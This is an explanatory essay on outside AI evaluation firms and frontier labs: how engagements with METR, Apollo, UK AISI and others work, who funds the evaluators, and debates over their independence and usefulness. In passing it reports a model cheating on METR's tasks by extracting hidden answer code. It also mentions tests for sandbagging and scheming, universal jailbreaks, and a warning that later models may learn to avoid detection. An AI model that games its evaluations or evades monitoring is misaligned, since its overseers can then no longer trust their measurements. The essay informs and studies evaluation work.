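# AI evaluation firms and the frontier labs they test: usefulness, independence and scale

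## What do outside AI evaluators do, and how did they become part of model releases?

AI evaluation is the planned testing of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold. Most of this testing happens inside the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A small number of outside evaluators, including nonprofits, government institutes and businesses, test models they did not build. An evaluation firm is an outside evaluator that earns revenue from evaluations or from products based on them. Most outside evaluators look for severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or escaping the control of the people running it.

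People disagree about what the public gets from outside evaluation. Evaluators may catch dangers that a lab would miss. They may also be doing work that the lab owes the public anyway, or improving the reputation of a company that picks its own evaluators. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing what evaluators do and what happens to their results.

Labs use a few standard documents to set out their safety policies and report test results. A lab's safety framework is its published policy on severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, these frameworks usually have two stages. The lab first tests whether a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. If it does, the lab adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The lab reports its tests and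 safeguards in a system card, which it publishes with the model. Some labs also write periodic risk reports, in which they argue how dangerous their models are and how far they have contained the danger. In the system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as "low rather than very low" and refers readers to its August 2026 risk report for the reasons.

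Tests of capability, tendency and safeguards need quite different set-ups, and outside evaluators ran all three on GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model that OpenAI released in June 2026. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, biologists asked a version of the model without trained refusals to design genetic sequences that get past the screening software of commercial DNA makers. On most attempts it found a known method that beat one commercial screening program, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

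A test of tendency, which researchers usually call "propensity", examines what the model does when it has a choice. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, to see whether it would hide its ability. OpenAI reports in the system card that the model's accuracy did not drop.

In a safeguard test, evaluators leave a model's protections on and try to get past them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, looked for universal jailbreaks, which are attack patterns that each work across many different requests. It found some in every round of cybersecurity testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the ones it knew of before launch, and UK AISI expects to find more similar ones.

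Confusing a model's refusals with its underlying ability leads to bad conclusions. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI meant to launch refused SecureBio's DNA task outright. That is decent evidence about the refusals, but it doesn't show how well the model could do the task for someone who got past them.

### One engagement from start to finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in California, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Both METR and OpenAI published accounts of the work, so readers can follow it from start to finish.

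The evaluation was meant to determine whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, which would put it over the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The tester worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts that show some of the terms the company sets for outside testers. Testers must submit any publication for written approval, and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. One excerpt exempts academic work on the generally available version of a model from confidentiality, so testers have the least freedom to publish while the lab is deciding whether to release the model.

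According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided access to the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, both through an API (a connection for sending requests to a model on the lab's own servers). It also provided the model's raw chain of thought (the working text it writes before answering), a guide to setting up the model in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

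The evaluator then has to get the model to do its best, which the field calls elicitation. On long tasks a model works inside a harness, software that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry. A poor harness or a small budget of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) produces a low score that reflects the test setup more than the model's ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI cybersecurity test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still climbing at 100 million, so even the higher score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

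METR had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol because it cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, too wide for the estimate to be useful.

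METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR was open that its own test had not produced a reliable measurement and that its conclusion relied partly on evidence from the company it was evaluating.

The lab then reads the draft. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For the test of GPT-5 a year earlier, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that OpenAI received an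 interim report on 1 August 2025, six days before METR published its report. The published version left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report. Sato wrote that these omissions did not affect the conclusions.

The system card comes last, and many readers go no further. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has one paragraph on METR's work, marked as OpenAI's own summary and linked to the full report. It mentions the unusual rate of cheating, METR's refusal to rely on the time horizon, and the judgment about automated research, but gives none of the three estimates. It adds OpenAI's own explanation that the cheating may come from better instruction following and from training the model to persist. It omits METR's warning that if later models show far fewer faults of this sort, they may have learned to avoid detection.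 The summary is accurate in what it includes, but it gives readers less cause for concern than METR's report does.

### Reviewing the lab's analysis, or testing by another method

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its own tasks. In other engagements, the outside evaluator runs no tests and reviews the lab's own analysis. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its argument about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might covertly undermine the work it does, and METR assessed the evidence and reasoning. OpenAI asked for something similar in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The worry was that a malicious user could retrain it into a more dangerous model. OpenAI had tried this itself, at some expense, and it asked outsiders to criticise its method and results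 over several weeks rather than repeat the training. It changed the procedure in response to their recommendations and explained why it rejected the ones it did not adopt.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this sort of review "confirmation", and calls testing by a different method "robustness". (It also lists "supplementation", in which outsiders provide expertise the lab lacks, as when OpenAI had biologists try out their own scenarios and rate how much the model would help a novice.) Confirmation can include rerunning the lab's tests, which sometimes exposes plain errors in the original run, but more often it means reading the lab's documents. A good reader notices when a lab treats a lack of evidence for something as evidence against it. But the Forum, whose members are the companies under review, concedes that documents describe a system as designed, and that a reader will miss faults that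 appear only when it runs. A reviewer also starts from the lab's choice of what to look for.

An outside evaluator using a different method can find a danger that nobody at the lab thought to test, and agreement between two methods is stronger evidence than one method checked twice. But the evaluator has to be good at elicitation, often with less time and less knowledge of the model than the lab has. In practice, independent testing and review of the lab's results overlap. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol began as an independent test and ended up relying partly on the lab's results. When a system card reports that an outside evaluator's findings are "consistent" with the lab's, the value of that agreement depends a good deal on how much of the evidence the evaluator produced.

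### From informal pilots to regular testing

The practice began in early 2023, when ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team wanted to know whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles in the wild. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) calls these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation". OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a task) and never had the version released to the public. METR later played down the work in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, writing that nobody should think it had audited either model. It described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations, with no right to disclose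 findings outside the labs and no formal expectation that the findings would affect release.

For a while the pilots seemed likely to lead nowhere. In May 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch published *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, which reviewed the labs one by one. As far as the public record showed, OpenAI was not using outside evaluators at that point. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including UK AISI, but only with safety training in place and without permission to fine-tune. The labs did point to external red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The post argued that this was a poor substitute, because a red-teamer might spend ten hours on a model, while an evaluation team brings a suite of tests that took some 10,000 hours to build. One commenter relayed a serious objection from a lab employee, who reportedly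 said that outside evaluators are slow and that labs are far better at eliciting capabilities from their own models.

The dates support the complaint. The list of model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has an entry for March 2023 and then none until GPT-4o in August 2024. Entries became frequent after that, and by 22 September 2026 the list had 15 entries. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the models' developers. The other three cover Chinese models, which METR tested without the companies' involvement.

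Government institutes became involved in the same period. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* (December 2024) named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes as part of the company's testing process. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British one is UK AISI. Government status does not guarantee access, though. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they worked.

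Private evaluators have specialised. METR concentrates on long autonomous tasks and the risk that people lose control of AI agents. According to *About Apollo*, Apollo Research studies scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned objectives, and ran its first pre-release test of an OpenAI model in 2024. SecureBio covers biology. Irregular tests hacking ability, partly through what OpenAI calls "Capture-the-Flag-style" evaluations, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Transluce builds tools for finding unexpected behaviour in models, and Faculty, a British AI company, red-teams models for misuse.

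Outside testing is now routine at the largest labs, but their policies give them discretion over when to use it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". Most outside testing still happens before release and through an API, although METR has begun to place embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access to its staff and systems.

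*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides the best count of how much testing outsiders do. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards from frontier developers to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. Funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

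These figures cover only what labs, evaluators and funders disclose. Outside work that never reaches a system card makes the outside share look smaller than it is. For example, one company that answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, declined to name the organisations it used for evaluation. Undisclosed payments would make the outsiders look more independent of the labs than they are. A count of citations also gives a quick benchmark run the same weight as a month of attacks on a model's safeguards, so the 68% is a fair guide to what readers of system cards see but only a rough guide to who does the work.

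## Who pays the evaluators, and what do they sell?

Labs pay outside evaluators for tests, donors give them grants, venture investors buy shares in them, governments award them contracts, and ordinary businesses buy software they develop alongside their testing. Labs also give evaluators free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. Many evaluators combine two or three of these sources.

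Each arrangement makes the evaluator depend on someone. An evaluator funded by fees needs repeat business from a handful of labs. A charity needs a few large donors to keep giving. Venture investors expect fast growth and eventually a sale or a stock-market listing, so a company that takes their money needs a much bigger market than safety tests for a few labs. A government can change its priorities, and a lab can usually withdraw free access. An evaluator that sells software has more customers and depends little on any one of them, but they may want products that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

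### Donations and free access to models

METR takes no cash from AI companies. It relies on donations, including some from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts. It also receives some government money. UK AISI is one of its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. METR's *Why donate?* page adds that it cannot accept gifts made "by or at the direction of" frontier lab employees, so an executive could not donate by asking a foundation to send the money.

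METR's rule used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of short forum posts, METR's founder Beth Barnes wrote that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of the conflicting incentives that METR was "definitely not immune from".

Turning this money down has not left METR short of funds. Its first large institutional grant came in October 2024, when the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists based at the conference organisation TED, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for joint work on testing models before release (RAND, 2024). In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR asked for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. It has since secured commitments of around $71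 million over six months, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. That is nearly five times the $15 million it had asked for, though some of the commitments may cover more than a year. By then METR had around 35 employees and was finding it harder to recruit researchers than to raise money.

Critics still question METR's independence. They include David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and point to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes nothing from AI companies or their executives. Both claims can be true, because the wording of METR's donation rule covers people who work at a lab but not someone who owns shares in Anthropic without working there. METR's broader policy is to disclose in its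 reports any conflict of interest it has been unable to remove.

The labs do give METR tokens, in amounts it describes as "significant", and it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes listed free access as another conflicting incentive, and noted that several labs provided it for research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. With $71 million in commitments, METR could buy a good many tokens for public models, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model because the lab does not sell it. Even if METR refused every free token for public models, it would still need the lab's consent to test the next one before release. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not pay for the evaluation, but METR still needed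 Anthropic's permission.

Transluce is also a nonprofit, and it accepts donations that METR would refuse. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* commits it to publishing each year the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. For 2025, 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were all unrestricted, so the donors could not tie them to a particular project, and none came from the labs themselves. The policy also rules out funding that would give a funder editorial control or put an area of research off limits.

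Even so, people who worked at two of the leading labs supplied 38% of Transluce's revenue. This matters even if the donors don't interfere, because much of a lab employee's wealth is likely to be in the lab's shares, so Transluce probably raises more money when Anthropic does well. Transluce publishes the figures, which lets readers take this into account, and most evaluators disclose less. However, its policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked at a lab when they gave, so the 32% would not include someone who left Anthropic last year and kept their shares.

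Transluce may also take payment from a lab for an evaluation if it discloses the payment and requires the lab to do the same, including when the lab uses the result to satisfy a regulator. As of 3 November 2026, it had done no paid evaluations. It can accept compute credits, which it discloses in any research that uses them. It owns no shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

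Under its stricter rule, METR forgoes donations from lab employees, one of the few groups with both a lot of money and a strong interest in AI safety. METR can manage without them, but a newer organisation might have to depend on a single foundation instead. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, illustrates this kind of dependence. Its *Funders* page lists about $26 million in 2026 from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, including a single general grant of $22.7 million in October. Epoch may have complete editorial freedom, but it could not easily replace a donor of that size.

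### Why evaluation start-ups fail, and why safety was an exception

Companies that have tried to sell evaluations, an obvious alternative to this dependence on donors, have a poor record. Thomas Liao (2025) writes in *Why eval startups fail* that he had seen the same pattern in every wave of generative AI. Developers face many new models, and some of them start a business to find out which is best and sell the answer to other developers. He had not seen any of these businesses succeed "outside the safety evals niche", partly, he argues, because people who can design and run good evaluations can make more money doing something else.

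The TechRadar opinion piece *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* argues that a company building an AI product cannot separate evaluation from the product. An outside platform can check whether an answer resembles benchmark data, but not whether the company's own users would consider it good. A ranking of models also loses most of its value when the next model comes out.

Safety testing avoids some of this. Outside safety tests are useful to a lab partly because they provide an independent judgment, which its own engineers cannot. The work also calls for skills that a lab may need only occasionally, such as those of a virologist or a professional hacker. Donors fund much of this testing, so several of the best-known safety evaluators never had to find paying customers. That makes Liao's exception slightly weaker evidence of commercial demand.

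His generalisation is also out of date. LMArena, a company that ranks models using public feedback, launched a paid evaluation service in September 2025. By December its sales were running at more than $30 million a year, and it then raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models, and that kind of service is much easier to sell to a lab than a test that might delay a release.

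Investors have also put large sums into safety and security testers. The figures below come from the companies' own press releases. Irregular (2025), which works for OpenAI and Anthropic, raised $80 million when its annual revenue was in the millions. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, raised $40 million. Alice (2026), which simulates malicious prompts for labs including Anthropic and Google, raised $140 million and reported annual revenue approaching $100 million.

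Testing for labs is only part of what these companies do. Gray Swan sells businesses software that blocks attacks on the AI systems they use. Alice spent nearly a decade tracking fraud and extremism on the big online platforms, and Google is a customer for that work too. Having other customers makes the companies less dependent on any one lab's fees, but it also gives them another reason to stay on good terms with the labs, because lab work helps them sell to everyone else. In its funding announcement, Gray Swan says that 11 recent system cards cite it and that every major frontier lab trusts it. Losing access to a lab might therefore hurt such a company's marketing much more than its fee income.

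An evaluation firm's investors may eventually get their money back by selling the firm, and the labs are among the richest potential buyers. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, as one of four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Goodfire's refusal counts in its favour, but an evaluator whose investors could one day sell it to the company it is evaluating has a conflict of interest that does not show up in its fee income.

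### Apollo Research and the case for safety as a business

Apollo Research began as a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that provides a legal home for such projects. On 20 January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose founding documents commit it to a stated public benefit. Its directors must weigh that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests, but they have a lot of discretion in how they do so. Under Delaware law, which many American start-ups choose, only shareholders can sue if the directors fail to balance the two properly.

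Apollo Research (2026) said it stopped operating as a nonprofit mainly so that it could grow. Demand for its research and evaluations was rising quickly, and it expected to struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It also thought frontier AI safety would become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. It raised a first round of investment led by the venture firm 50Y, with Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and others. It also set up a separate product team, which is starting with software for monitoring and controlling AI coding agents. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research.

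Apollo took two steps to protect its mission during the conversion. Donors had paid for the nonprofit's research, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property that the new company wanted, and bought it at that price. It also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He has some influence because he can argue, object and resign in public, but the board had three seats at the time and the announcement mentions no veto, so the other two directors can outvote him.

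Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, set out the reasoning in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), a personal post published alongside the announcement. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means systems that can automate AI safety research, for example by competently running projects that would take a human expert six months or more. He thinks companies selling safety products are "an actively bad idea" unless improving the product for paying customers also reduces extreme risks from AGI, because the market will otherwise pull them away from more useful work.

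He believes the two align in some areas, based on two assumptions. He expects the first systems of this kind to be scaled-up versions of current ones, so a tool for watching today's agents will still be useful later. He also expects solutions to one problem to help with others. For example, a business wants to stop its AI agents from leaking private information, while a lab wants to know whether a model it uses internally is scheming. These failures are quite different, but a well-calibrated monitoring system built for one could be adapted to the other. Leaks are more common, so they provide far more data to learn from. Access controls that protect a company from malicious employees would also restrict a misaligned model.

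Hobbhahn also expected that automated safety research could make good use of $10 million to $100 million of computing in 2026 or 2027, and he guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy on average. He notes that IT security is about 5–10% of the size of the IT market, and thinks AI safety could plausibly become a similarly large business. If so, he would rather the leading companies belonged to people who worry about extreme risks, because a company that only reacts to its customers' complaints will act too late to prevent a catastrophe.

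Hobbhahn warns that a company might start by selling safety evaluations to labs, then discover that the labs will pay more for capability tests or for the practice environments they use to train models. Monitoring software can also be used to measure capability. At each step, someone could argue that the extra revenue helps safety in the long run, and Hobbhahn says he personally worries about motivated reasoning here. One commenter on the post replied that successful start-ups usually change direction at least once, so founders should build whatever sells and return to safety when they are bigger. This may well be good business advice, but it is close to the drift that worries Hobbhahn.

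Customers pay to avoid their own losses, but most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people. Economists call such harm an externality. Suppose a monitoring product would prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which the business buying it would bear $1 million. The business has reason to pay up to $1 million for it, but up to $2 million for a rival product that prevents $2 million of the business's own losses and does nothing for anyone else. Published safety research is even harder to sell, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay.

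The best reply is that harms to customers and harms to the public sometimes overlap. If an AI agent secretly uses a company's computers to run unauthorised tasks, the company gets a larger bill, and the same behaviour is a warning sign of a model escaping human control. The company will therefore pay to catch it for its own reasons. This argument works fairly well for agent monitoring, which Hobbhahn considers the most obvious candidate product, though he adds that practice has not yet confirmed it. It works badly for biological weapons. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions has no special reason to pay for tests of whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, because a pandemic would hurt the bank about as much as competitors that paid nothing. Much of outside evaluators' work is of this kind, and the realistic payers for it are donors, governments and the labs themselves.

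### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic has chosen to pay evaluators directly, at least for now. On 18 September 2026 it announced that Faculty, the AI business that the consulting company Accenture bought in March, would lead a team of embedded evaluators at Anthropic. They will red-team its models, assess alignment and test safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in this area.

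Anthropic and Accenture have each committed $1 billion, but neither has published a price for the evaluations, so the figure should not be read as the value of a contract. The two companies also describe the money differently. Anthropic's phrase covers capacity for embedded evaluation, while Accenture described its commitment as an investment in "AI safety", which could include a lot of other work. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) puts the sum at roughly $200 million a year from each company. That is less than 0.3% of a year's revenue for Accenture, which took in $18.72 billion in a single quarter, but it is a large sum for outside evaluation, nearly three times what METR raised in its six months.

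Accenture's size is the best argument for the arrangement. A start-up with two or three lab clients could fail if one left, but Accenture could lose Anthropic's evaluation fees with little effect on its business. Faculty had already tested models for leading labs, so it could start soon. The deal is also non-exclusive, so Anthropic can hire other evaluators and Accenture can work for other labs.

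But the fees are the smaller part of the relationship. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture had announced a joint business group to sell AI services built on Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, tens of thousands of its developers would get Anthropic's coding tool, and the companies planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "our largest ever deployment". An unfavourable evaluation could therefore damage both a valuable partnership and the reputation of a product that Accenture sells to its own clients. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs, a condition Accenture would have trouble meeting.

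Anthropic told reporters that it was paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. No such pool existed when it signed the deal. It was also talking to METR about taking part in embedded evaluation with METR's own money. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists OpenAI's first group of assessors as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which are likewise a mix of donation-funded organisations and companies with investors to repay.

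## Do outside evaluators do work the labs should do themselves?

Critics sometimes complain that outside evaluators do work the labs should do themselves. This complaint combines three claims. The first is that donors and taxpayers pay for safety tests that the company building the model should fund. The second is that outsiders end up having to show that a model is dangerous, when its developer should have to show that it is safe. The third is that evaluators may help labs build more capable models, because a good test shows what a model can't yet do and the lab may be able to train the next model on it. Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

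### Who should pay for the tests

The subsidy claim starts from the principle, accepted in other industries, that a company whose product may be dangerous pays to check it. Drug companies, for example, pay for their own trials. In AI, by contrast, donors fund METR and British taxpayers fund UK AISI.

Free outside evaluation subsidizes a lab only if it replaces work the lab would otherwise have paid for, and mostly it doesn't seem to. Labs run about two-thirds of the evaluations in their system cards themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities, and found that the companies' research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release. Papers are a loose proxy for spending, and the data end in March 2025. Even so, if METR closed, the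 labs would probably still have large testing teams, though they would lose a second opinion.

Labs also put resources into outside evaluations. METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, took a lot of Anthropic's time. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believes know more than anyone about measuring this speedup, met frequently with METR's team and collected data for it, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Through this staff time and the free tokens, the lab also subsidizes the evaluator.

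The better version of the complaint is that the donors could have funded something else. *What's the deal with evals*, a sceptical forum post, remarks that funders seem "particularly enchanted" with evaluations and tries to reconstruct why. Good measurement lets people show policymakers that a warning sign is real instead of relying on impressions. That is a decent reason for a charity to pay for results that the public will see, but a much weaker reason to pay for a test whose results are read mainly by the lab.

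The obvious remedy is for the lab to pay, as Anthropic is paying Accenture. That moves the cost to the company that creates the risk, but it also leaves the evaluator hoping for more work from the company it is judging. It probably also changes which work gets done, since a lab has more reason to hire a virologist for a few weeks than to commission a critique of its own risk report. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising. It would be sensible for labs to pay for routine tests, preferably through a pool they don't control, and for donations to fund work that labs are unlikely to buy. Payment doesn't affect the other two claims, because a lab that pays for a test can still leave outsiders to prove the danger and can still use the results to improve its model.

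### The case that tests are useless without binding rules

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), goes beyond the complaint about money and thinks evaluation is harmful, should get no more funding, and perhaps should be stopped altogether.

A test that finds a danger reduces risk only if somebody then adds safeguards, delays the release or abandons the model. Apollo Research once listed the assumptions behind its own work, and the first two were that regulations would require independent outside audits and would require action when an evaluation raised concerns. The adviser replies that no such regulations exist, and knows of no model that an outside evaluation has blocked or delayed. The adviser concludes that evaluations are worth little until the law forbids dangerous capabilities.

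The next premise is that talent and money are limited. Evaluation has become a standard career for people who want to work between technical research and policy, so it takes effort away from campaigning for the rules that would make evaluation useful. The adviser adds that evaluators depend on the labs for access, which sometimes gives them a reason to side with the labs against regulation. If both premises hold, a donor who cares about catastrophic risk should fund campaigning first.

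The adviser's premise about rules is too strong. People who answered the adviser pointed to the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and one thought that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed. That is only a partial answer. A law meets the adviser's point if it requires an outside test or attaches consequences to a bad result, but not if it merely makes labs publish their safety policies. Labs also act on some findings without any legal duty. OpenAI, for example, worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol. Voluntary action is unreliable, especially when it would mean giving up a launch, but it shows that tests can have some effect without binding rules.

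The usual reply to the concern about diverted effort is that legislators can require a test much more easily if it already exists and someone knows how to run it. Otherwise they have to create a broad authority and trust it to invent the methods later, which takes more political will. This is a good argument for having some evaluators, but donors can't use it to decide how many to fund, and it weakens over time if the groundwork keeps improving and no legislation follows.

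Evaluators do spend some of their effort on lawmakers. METR's *Updates* page lists written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate on 30 September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents, and responses to government consultations going back to June 2023. The adviser would probably not be satisfied, because explaining how to anticipate incidents is very different from campaigning for a ban. Much of the disagreement is about whether anything short of a ban would work. People who think it wouldn't will see technical testimony as a distraction, while those who expect rules to tighten step by step will see it as part of the job.

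Experts also need the information, whatever lawmakers do with it. In its November study, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz writes that the study moved many people towards expecting powerful AI sooner, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He was surprised that they hadn't expected it, since people inside the labs had been saying much the same thing for months. His complaint supports the evaluators' case, because many informed readers who had discounted the claim when it came from the labs believed it when it came from METR.

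### Who has to prove what

The adviser's remaining argument is that the burden of proof should fall on the labs. In 2023 many of the leading experts in AI warned publicly that it might cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely that is, when it might happen and how to prevent it. The adviser argues that when experts cannot agree on whether a project could kill everyone, the people running it should have to show that it won't, and should stop until they can. Evaluators start from the opposite default, letting development continue unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. UK AISI says openly that it does not aim to declare any system safe, so a model can get through its tests and go on sale without anyone having shown that it is safe.

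Evaluators didn't choose this default. In most countries a company may build whatever the law does not forbid, and anyone who wants a restriction has to persuade the legislature. One reply to the adviser cited American drug regulation, where the burden of proof moved to manufacturers in stages. They have had to show that a new drug is safe since 1938 and that it works since 1962, and Congress acted both times after a medical disaster. This history explains why the public bears the burden now, but it doesn't show that the public should. If anything, it suggests that the burden normally moves after a disaster.

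A harder problem is that nobody knows what a proof of safety would look like. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, reliably forecast what future models will do, or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. A model may fail at a dangerous task only because testers did not elicit its full ability, and this would still be true if the burden moved to the labs. A lab would have to argue from several kinds of imperfect evidence, and someone else would have to judge the argument. Campaigners for a ban see this as a reason to stop building, while others would accept evidence that falls short of proof.

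Anthropic's risk reports already work a little like this, with the lab making an argument and METR reviewing it. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

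METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It still agreed, because other evidence since the model's release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field. That evidence included METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports of anyone using the model to do so.

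If the burden of proof lay with the developer, Anthropic's argument would have failed at that point, and Anthropic would have had to produce a better one. Instead METR filled the gap, partly with the results of its own tests. This is an unusually clear example of an evaluator doing work the lab should have done. In METR's defence, ignoring relevant evidence it knew about would have given readers a worse answer about the actual risk. METR also judged Anthropic's argument separately from the risk itself, so readers can see that Anthropic had not made its case, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. But only a rule could have attached a consequence to Anthropic's failure to make its case.

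The argument covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A developer required to prove safety first would need to finish the argument before it had the next model.

### Whether good tests help labs build stronger models

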